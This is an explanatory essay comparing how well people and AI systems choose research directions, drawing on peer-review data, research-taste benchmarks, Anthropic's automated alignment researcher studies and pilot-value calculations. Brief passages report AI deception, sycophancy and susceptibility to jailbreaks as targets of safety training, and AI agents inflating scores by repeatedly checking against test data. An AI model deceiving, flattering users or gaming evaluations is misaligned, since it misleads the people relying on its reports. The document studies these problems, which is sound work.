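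Even people who know the work well seem to have difficulty judging it. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, authors typically gave their own papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% were accepted. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, quality scores had no detectable relationship with citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, the correlation was 0.22, which is still weak. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

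These results fit the finding that grant reviewers agreed more about poor applications than about good ones. They fit less well with the NIH data, where the very best scores were the most informative. But an advantage that small might not show up among 414 accepted papers.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Review scores mix several qualities, and citations depend on many things besides the idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question with a definite answer: given descriptions of two methods, which performs better on a set of standard tests?

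In one study, researchers took pairs of methods and their results from published papers. For 45 pairs in language-model research, they recruited 25 specialists to predict which method performed better, with five specialists for each of five topics such as reasoning and alignment. Most of the specialists had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction and gave a written reason. The majority vote of the five specialists was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than tossing a coin.

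With only 45 pairs, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 63%. So the experiment rules out great skill at this task but not modest skill.

Counting only the best-performing specialist on each topic raises the accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those specialists by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by tossing a coin, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some specialists had a talent for the task. Testing for that would require scoring the same specialists again on new pairs.

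Several features made the task harder than an everyday choice of direction. Wen and colleagues chose a difficult subset of pairs, and the ideas came from published papers, so hopeless ideas had mostly dropped out already. A researcher can also spend far longer than nine minutes. In other ways, the task was easier than choosing between H and A. It asked only which method would work better, leaving out importance, cost and what others were doing. The specialists were also often misled by mathematical complexity, favouring the more elaborate method when it was in fact the worse one. (The language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task did better than the specialists.)

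### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which tested whether an AI system's ideas led to better research than human researchers' ideas when carried out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from had rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the human researchers' proposals.

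"The Ideation-Execution Gap" recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from a topic they had said they preferred. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the other 24. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers didn't know the source of their idea. They had three months to carry it out and could adjust experimental details such as datasets, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a four-page paper with code. A new group of 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews.

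The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas initially scored higher than human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further. The reversal is less certain, because the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point.

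Poor execution probably doesn't explain the gap. People who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Some AI proposals included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Si and colleagues still found the same pattern after removing the six ideas affected by this change.

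The ideas had weaknesses that were hard to see on paper. One AI proposal called for a dataset that didn't exist. Others turned out to need a lot of computing or to barely improve on simple alternatives. Reviewers' enthusiasm for that system's proposals was a poor guide to how the research would turn out. The result is much weaker evidence about AI systems in late 2026, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can test parts of an idea before proposing it.

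The study's findings about the reviewers are less likely to go out of date. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and scored the proposal on that basis. They rarely commented on missing comparisons or flaws in the experimental design, which became obvious once there were results.

The human ideas kept almost the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but this doesn't show that reviewers judged them well, because the ranking can change completely while the average stays the same. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was only 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas, so the AI proposals that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended, if anything, to get lower excitement scores afterwards.

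These correlations are rough, because each comes from about 20 ideas and the final scores contain errors. The true correlation for human ideas could be as high as 0.57. Even so, the initial scores would have given a researcher little help in picking the best idea from either group.

### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

Luck inflates the top score in a long list, as in the earlier example of 200 equally good directions. This also happens when the proposals differ in value. Suppose a researcher scores 20 proposals whose true values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The researcher's scoring errors follow the same distribution.

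Since each score is the true value plus an independent error, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning proposal will therefore look worth about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

Half of the variation in scores comes from true value and half from error, so the best estimate of any proposal's value is half its score. The winning proposal is worth about 1.32 on average, and the other 1.32 of its score is error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It happens because a proposal is more likely to come first if the researcher has overrated it.

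Choosing the winner is still the right decision, since a proposal picked at random would be worth zero on average and even a perfect judge would get only 1.87. But it would be a mistake to take the winner's score of 2.64 at face value, and perhaps to commit six months or reject a well-understood alternative because of it.

The assumption of equal spreads is not too pessimistic. If two judges made independent errors of this size, their scores would have a correlation of 0.5. The correlations between the NeurIPS committees were 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, and those committees each had several reviewers and a finished paper to read. For a single grant reviewer, about a quarter of the variation in scores reflects the application. With errors that large, the best-looking of 20 proposals would appear to be worth 3.7 but would actually be worth 0.93. Even this may overstate how well reviewers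 judge proposals, because reviewers who share a fashion or a blind spot will agree with one another without being right.

The researcher can apply the same correction to H and A. Suppose A scored 2.64, the highest of 20 AI proposals. The researcher scores H at only 1.5, but has worked on it for months, so the error in that score has a spread of 0.5. The correction multiplies H's score by 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, which gives 1.2. A's corrected score is 1.32, so its lead shrinks from 1.14 to 0.12. If the researcher's errors about the AI's proposals had a spread of 1.5 instead of 1, A's corrected score would be 0.81, and H would be the better choice.

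### When a larger pool helps

An AI can write 200 proposals as easily as 20. If the extra proposals are as varied in value as the first 20, and the researcher judges them just as accurately, the true value of the top-rated proposal rises from 1.32 to 1.94. But its apparent value rises from 2.64 to 3.88, so the researcher also overrates it by more.

The benefit disappears if the researcher judges the larger pool less accurately.

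| Number of proposals | Spread of judging errors | Winner looks worth | Winner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
| 200 | 2 | 6.14 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 3 | 8.68 | 0.87 |

When the spread of errors exceeds about 1.8, the researcher would do better with the original 20 proposals. The winner from the larger pool would still look much more impressive, so the researcher would have no sign that the larger pool had made things worse.

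Errors could easily grow this much. Someone with 80 hours to choose among proposals can spend four hours on each if there are 20, but only 24 minutes on each if there are 200. AI-written proposals may also be harder to judge in the same reading time, because they don't have the vague wording and gaps in detail that often reveal a weak human proposal.

The AI proposals in Si and colleagues' study may be an example of the curse. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes how the system generated thousands of initial ideas, then developed and ranked the survivors. If the ranking favoured ideas that read well, and the human reviewers did too, selection would have inflated the scores before anyone ran an experiment. Nobody has measured how much of the later fall in scores this explains.

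Having another AI read proposals first doesn't necessarily help. Li and Chen gave a language model 26 pairs of proposals to judge. In each pair, one proposal described the next version of an idea, which its authors had carried out, and the other was an AI's untested rewrite. Overall, the judge chose the untested rewrite in ten pairs, the authors' version in 13, and neither consistently in the other three. An untested idea isn't always worse, but a judge can't tell from the text alone which claims have held up in an experiment.

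Extra proposals also help less if they are alike. If the true values of 200 proposals have a spread of only 0.5, the winner is worth about 0.61, less than half as much as the winner of 20 more varied ones. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, conference organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a similar problem with submissions that make small variations on the same theme, and think generative AI is making it worse. Asking the AI for proposals that rest on different assumptions is therefore more useful than just asking for a larger number.

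A large pool is most valuable when a few directions are worth far more than the rest. This may well be true of research, since the 137,215 NIH grants in the analysis led to an average of 291 citations each but a median of only 116. If true values have extreme highs but errors in judging them don't, an exceptionally high score is more likely to be accurate, and halving it would be too large a correction. If the errors also have extreme highs, perhaps because some proposals are unusually persuasive, an exceptional score deserves more suspicion.

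A researcher with 200 proposals can keep much of the benefit by reading in two stages. People seem to be better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work, so a quick first reading can remove the clearly poor proposals and leave most of the 80 hours for the remaining few. If two or three still look about equally promising, a small pilot of each will usually be more informative than another reading.

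## How good are AI systems at choosing what to research?

People seem to do only slightly better than chance when they choose among plausible research directions, so an AI could be a useful adviser without being very good at choosing. Some researchers have tested AI systems by running the experiments the systems chose, and others by comparing the systems' choices with people's. Running the experiments gives firmer evidence, but so far researchers have done this only for choices that a few days of computing can settle.

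### Choosing experiments on a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. It splits the work between two agents. The model under test, the designer, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The designer interprets the report and decides what to try next. They repeat this until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI models, or until 120 hours have passed.

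Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. They include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. For comparison, 24 human experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature, then worked as designers with the same coder and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's result is its average over six attempts per task, so the comparison slightly favours the humans.

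The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best experts need to reach the same score. If the best expert's solution took 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing as the best experts. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to between 87% and 23% as much computing. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and the multiplier often varies enormously between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

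Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months. The quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The recent acceleration is therefore in how soon models reach a good solution.

The models also did less to check whether a result was due to chance, which matters when deciding when to stop. The strongest humans first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. If a model like this advised the researcher in week nine to drop direction H because of one disappointing result, the researcher should ask whether a second run would give the same result.

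TasteVal is good evidence that AI can choose experiments well once someone has chosen the problem and the score. Scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes, so the models could learn quickly from their mistakes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and no experts worked without the score, so their results might have fallen just as much. Still, the drop suggests that some of the models' skill depends on having a clear target.

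Suppose the researcher has settled on direction A and has a reliable measure of how well an internal signal reveals misbehaviour. TasteVal gives them good reason to let Opus 5.5 plan the experiments, but no reason to think Opus 5.5 was right to prefer A to H.

### Predicting which idea will work

An AI that could predict results without running experiments would help earlier in the process. Wen and colleagues also tested AI systems in the study where specialists did slightly worse than a coin toss at picking the better of two methods. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published methods labelled with the winner, and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, and in 64.4% of the 45 pairs that the specialists judged. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on that kind of question could be from about 50% to 77%.

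Models without this training did about as well as guessing, including o3, one of OpenAI's best reasoning models in 2025. But each model judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. A model that had some ability to pick the better method but tended to prefer whichever came first would have scored badly, so the result may understate the untrained models' ability.

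The trained system gives a verdict without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to about 48%. A researcher who uses the accurate version has no argument to check and can rely only on its track record, so following it is almost pure deference. That version was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, which it can't have memorised, from the study in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas.

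In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A version that also explained its predictions reached 71.35%, so giving checkable reasons no longer reduced accuracy as much. The test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, so this partly tests whether the model can recognise what worked in a known period. However, Mule and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to newer pairs from other fields.

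These predictors could help the researcher choose between two ways of reading a model's internal activity, because both would be judged by the same score. But they can't compare A with H, because no benchmark measures the value of both.

### Choosing among its own experiments

In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), AI agents chose the questions as well. Six models, working alone and in teams, read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments based on each paper. They forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they deserved to be run. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, so Kanke could also see the results of the experiments the agents had rejected.

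Three AI auditors judged the results, and two further AI judges searched for earlier work. Together they rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents were much worse at identifying their best proposals. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written down first was the favourite about 35% of the time, and the three-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance.

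The agents' forecasts were more accurate than assigning every experiment the average success rate. They weren't detectably better than forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. The agents' own reading and searching therefore gave them no measurable advantage in judging their ideas. On this evidence, it is unsafe to assume that an AI that has spent hours on a proposal can judge it better than a fresh copy could after a quick look.

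No human judged the experiments, and two of the three auditors were among the models under test. The agents also knew that all their proposals would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent, and at that price running all five makes more sense than relying on the ranking.

### Do AI systems choose what people choose?

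Finding out which of two six-month projects would turn out better is expensive, so several studies compare models' choices with people's instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest to our researcher's decision. It tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced safety researchers. The researchers first discussed their disagreements, and only judgements they felt strongly about were kept. On the resulting 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues estimate that one researcher would agree with the others 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

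If the researcher's colleagues preferred H and Fable 5 preferred A, this would be some reason to expect other safety researchers to side with the colleagues. It wouldn't show which direction would produce better research, because nobody carried out the proposals. The discussions may also have made the researchers agree more without making them more accurate, as happened on grant panels.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose what a research project should do next. Each of the 80 questions paired a future direction recommended in a recent machine-learning paper with a plausible direction from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders. They chose the paper's own direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, where random answers would give 25%. They chose the other direction both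 times in 15% to 36.2% of cases, and in the rest their choice depended on the order.

These scores beat random answers, but always picking the direction whose wording was closer to the rest of the project would have done better, matching the authors' choice in 80% of the pairs. Ten people who tried a subset of the pairs chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair only once, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but it shows that the authors' preferences were far from obvious to other people. The models were older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

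Another approach is to ask an AI to reconstruct research that people have already done. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, used 152 papers that a leading AI conference had selected for talks. For each paper, they gave an agent a broad topic and the earlier papers it built on, then scored the agent's ideas against a checklist drawn from the real paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's best idea for each paper averaged 0.29. When they gave the agent the real paper's idea and asked for an experimental plan, its score averaged 0.36.

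The agent found the problem much more often than the solution. Its best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 12% of those about the method. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Si, Chu and colleagues chose because its training data ended before the papers appeared. This makes the test fairer, but the result is weaker evidence about current models.

In the largest comparison, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four AI research fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. They scored matches on the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with more credit for rarer matches. Even the human papers scored only about 12% on average when compared with one another, and the AI proposals scored 18% of that. The proposals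 came closer in which papers they cited, at 26% of the human level.

Group size seems to explain only a small part of the gap. A typical group of AI proposals contained only 300, while each field had at least 1,136 human papers, and a larger group offers more chances of a match. But when Zhong and colleagues generated as many proposals as there were papers, matching improved only a little. The AI agents often worked on the same problems as people but rarely arrived at the same approach.

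### Why TasteVal and IdeaTaste seem to disagree

The studies tested different models, which may explain how AI could beat the best experts at designing experiments while its ideas are still so far from people's. IdeaTaste covers six models, mostly small or inexpensive, and none of the leaders on TasteVal. TasteVal scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so results from weaker models are a poor guide to the best ones.

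The agents also had different opportunities to learn. In TasteVal, a model could try an approach, see it fail and replace it the same day, while agents in IdeaTaste could only search the literature and write. A model might be poor at guessing the right approach in advance but very good at finding it by trial and error. Testing Opus 5.5 on IdeaTaste would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of models.

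The third difference is that TasteVal measures whether a solution worked, while IdeaTaste measures whether people had the same idea. People's choices of problem reflect fashion, funding and what their supervisors know, as well as merit, so an AI could do badly on IdeaTaste by proposing something better. An AI that always chose what researchers would have chosen anyway would also be a poor adviser, because it would repeat their mistakes.

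The IdeaTaste results show that the model that matches the most human ideas may not write the best proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest of all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer, but reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

Still, most of the unusual proposals don't seem to have been overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored a mix of 192 AI proposals and human papers without being told which was which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, AI proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points lower than that paper. Among proposals and papers with no match, the AI proposals scored 26 points lower.

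Three things weaken this evidence. The human papers came from projects that had gone well enough to publish, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. Reviewers judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-written, and some may have scored them lower because of that. Reviewers' expectations also poorly predict how an idea turns out. An unusual AI proposal therefore deserves some extra suspicion, but the researcher shouldn't reject A just because nobody else is working on it.

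### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two Anthropic studies gave AI systems longer to choose and test their own approaches to safety problems. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), examined how to train a strong model with help from only a weak one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are.

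In the experiment, a small "teacher" model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and a larger "student" had to learn from the teacher's imperfect answers. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 70%, but the student would have scored 80% after training on correct answers, then the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap and the result is 0.5.

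Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Several of the copies' successful methods came from directions that the researchers said they had expected to fail.

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the AI's advantage. The humans adapted known methods and had far less total working time. The AI agents could submit unlimited solutions and see each one's score on the test data, so the best score was partly due to luck. The results on new kinds of data are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened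 performance on coding.

One of the methods was also tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the most effective method, but in the full report it is one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The test covered a single method and a simple way of scoring it, so it is weak evidence that the other methods would fail too. It does show that a high score on a small version of a problem may not carry over to the real one.

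Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans. Having Claude write a large list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted computing power that they could have redirected after early signs of failure.

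Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste. This is plausible when each attempt takes hours and can be scored reliably, but it offers little help to someone who can run only one six-month project.

### Ten failures and 28 safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each test trained a small model for about 30 minutes.

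The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

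For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the AI's result is the best of about 150 tested methods, while each human idea was tried only once.

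The time the AI agents took is more informative about their taste. For the four behaviours where at least one human idea improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours of searching to beat the best human idea. Their early attempts were therefore worse than the best of the untested human ideas, and the agents pulled ahead by learning from results. This fits the explanation that AI is better at finding an approach by trial and error than at guessing it.

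Chen and colleagues then tested whether people should set the starting direction. They began 30 runs with a human idea, which the agents had to try first but could later abandon. In another 30 runs, the agents chose for themselves. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either.

In the April study, by contrast, starting directions helped a lot. Those directions were vague and served to spread the agents out, so their success isn't evidence that people had better ideas. Pushing the August agents towards variety may have been less useful because they began with a shared survey of the literature and worked on problems with many published solutions. Neither study tested these explanations for the difference.

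In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set produced a model that scored 65% for safety in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. So methods that AI chooses can work on a large commercial model, at least by this measure.

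In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Anthropic says it picked the April problem for its single objective measure, and that most safety problems are not so neat. The August team chose the ten behaviours and checked every benchmark by hand. Within those limits, the AI agents chose methods well enough that human suggestions produced no detectable improvement. Our researcher has to decide between H and A before anyone has chosen the problem or the measure of success.

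### Known biases in AI proposals

AI proposals differ from human ones in some ways that are consistent enough for a researcher to allow for. The best-documented difference is that AI proposals tend to combine existing work. In Si, Chu and colleagues' study, 78.4% of the agent's ideas mainly recombined elements of the papers it had received. People checked a sample of 20 by hand and found that 17 of the AI's ideas fitted this pattern, while none of the corresponding human ideas did.

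In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found the same tendency when they compared ideas from nine models with 11,683 published papers. Connecting separate lines of work was the motive for 12.1% of the human papers and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. The test probably exaggerated the difference, because it gave the models a few related papers and told them to look for gaps across those papers. Combining known methods isn't always a weakness. In TasteVal, 72% of the human experts' submissions combined published components, and no submission from a human or a model contained a truly new component.

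AI agents also tend to choose conventional and safe tests. Si, Chu and colleagues found that the agent's plans favoured widely used models and standard measures over ones designed for the question. The agent scored lowest at reconstructing papers that introduced a new benchmark (0.18, compared with 0.49 for papers that analysed existing systems). In Kanke's study, 47% of the experiments that agents ranked first passed their own thresholds, compared with 29% of those ranked last. If an AI recommends a direction because its first experiment is likely to succeed, the researcher should ask whether success would teach them anything.

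Different models often share preferences, so agreement between them is weak support for A. After reading one paper in Kanke's study, all four of the larger models, both alone and in teams, wrote down the same experiment first. In Trehan and Chopra's study, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction in 24 of the 80 pairs. Copies of one model can be even more alike. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique.

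The last bias is a reluctance to reject ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals before the research is done. It uses 1,099 proposals rebuilt from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Kanke describes the result as a strong bias towards approval. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposals are sound, and that an AI approves 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones. Its approval then raises the probability that a proposal is sound only from 50% to 53%. A rejection is much more informative, since it lowers the probability to 25%. This bias is a reason to ask an AI to choose between proposals instead of asking whether one of them is good.

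Developers can reduce some of these biases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried accepting only methods that an AI judge rated novel enough. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The novel methods matched or beat the others on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In simulated conversations, though, the novel method did much better on one behaviour and worse on another.

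### Which choices the evidence covers

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on choices made after the problem has been chosen. This may be partly because AI developers still choose the problems themselves. Kanke cites METR's early 2026 assessment of four leading developers, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

| Choice | Standard of success | Result |
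|---|---|---|
| Next experiment on a given problem | Measured scores | The best model needed less computing than the best expert (Jaffe and Sherburn) |
| Method for a given problem and measure | Benchmark scores | AI agents beat people, but with far more attempts (Wen, Qiu and colleagues; Chen, Wen and Kirchner) |
| Better of two methods, before testing | Published results | Trained models were right about 77% of the time (Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues) |
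| Best of an AI's own small experiments | AI auditors' ratings | No detectable gain over the experiment written first (Kanke) |
| Approach to a problem, without running experiments | Later human papers | Ideas reached 18% of the human level of matching (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Next direction for an existing project | Authors' recommendations | Older models agreed in 45% to 67.5% of cases (Trehan and Chopra) |
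| Better of two safety proposals | Experienced researchers' preferences | Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and people an estimated 77% (Baig and colleagues) |
| Which problem deserves months of work | How the work turned out | Not tested |
| When to abandon a direction | How the work turned out | Not tested |

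## How can a researcher test a proposal before committing to it?

No study has yet shown that AI can identify which problem deserves six months of work, so a researcher has good reason to test an AI's proposal before acting on it. The most direct test is a short pilot. Its value depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

### What a pilot is worth

When the researcher favoured H and the AI favoured A, the earlier calculation gave A a 0.61 probability of being the better direction. Suppose that A produces 10 units more than H if it is better and 10 units fewer if it is worse. A researcher who follows the AI at once can then expect to gain

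0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 10 = 2.2

A perfect pilot would always reveal the better direction, so the researcher would pursue A only when it was better and otherwise stay with H. This gives 0.61 × 10 = 6.1 units. The perfect pilot is therefore worth 6.1 − 2.2 = 3.9 units, and no pilot for this decision can be worth more.

A more realistic pilot might point to the better direction 80% of the time. It would sometimes make the researcher drop a good A, and sometimes let a bad A through:

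0.61 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.39 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.1

This pilot is worth 1.9 units. More generally, a pilot with accuracy *q* is worth 10 × (*q* − 0.61), so one that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.9 units. At 61% or below, a pilot is worth nothing, because even after a bad result, A would still be at least as likely as H to be better.

The researcher then has to compare this benefit with the output lost by spending time on the pilot. Suppose H would produce 25 units in six months. It would produce about 1.9 units in two weeks, so a two-week pilot that is 80% accurate but contributes nothing to either project only breaks even. But if the pilot consists of work that A would need anyway, the researcher loses those two weeks only when they go back to H. That happens 43% of the time, so the average loss falls to 0.8 units and the net benefit is about 1.1. It is therefore better to build the pilot from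 A's real first steps.

### When a wrong choice costs more

The potential loss can be much bigger than the potential gain. For example, the group's access to the data for H may expire next month, or the only colleague who can run H may leave if the project stalls. In the table, the gain from A stays at 10 units while the loss varies.

| Loss if A is worse | Expected gain from following the AI at once | Best choice without a pilot | Worth of a perfect pilot | Worth of an 80%-accurate pilot |
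|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | A | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | −1.7 | H | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | −13.5 | H | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | −33.0 | H | 6.1 | 0 |

Once the loss exceeds about 16, the researcher should stay with H unless a pilot supports A, even though A is still more likely to be better. An imperfect pilot is most valuable near this point, where the decision is closest. At a loss of 100, an 80%-accurate pilot is useless. Even if a good result raised the probability that A is better to 86%, the remaining 14% chance of losing 100 would outweigh the 86% chance of gaining 10.

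A large loss therefore calls for better evidence. If the loss is 50, a second 80%-accurate pilot adds 2.2 units, provided that its errors are independent of the first pilot's and the researcher pursues A only if both succeed. If the loss is 10, the second pilot adds only 0.3 units. To keep the errors independent, the researcher could run the second pilot on a different model with different data.

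A proposal needs less testing if the researcher can undo the decision to follow it. If they could recognise by week nine that A was failing and return to H, the loss might be only 5 units. A separate pilot would then be worth 0.3 units, and they might as well start on A and watch it closely.

### Predictions that an early result could refute

The 80% in these calculations is an illustration, and a real pilot's accuracy depends on why the researcher doubts A. Two weeks of work can show whether the internal signals are too noisy to use and how much computing they need, but very little about whether A will matter in five years. If the disagreement is really about A's importance, a successful pilot shouldn't change the researcher's mind much.

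Before the pilot starts, the researcher can ask the AI for a prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, the AI might predict that, in a small model, the signals will flag at least 75 of 100 deceptive answers and no more than 10 of 100 honest ones. "The signals will look promising" is too vague because it fits almost any result.

The researcher should also ask how likely the same result would be if A were the worse direction. Suppose the probability of a pass is 90% if A is better and 70% if H is better. A pass then raises the probability that A is better only from 0.61 to 0.67, because A would probably pass even if it were worse. If the pass probabilities are instead 80% and 20%, a pass raises the probability that A is better to 0.86, and a failure lowers it to 0.28.

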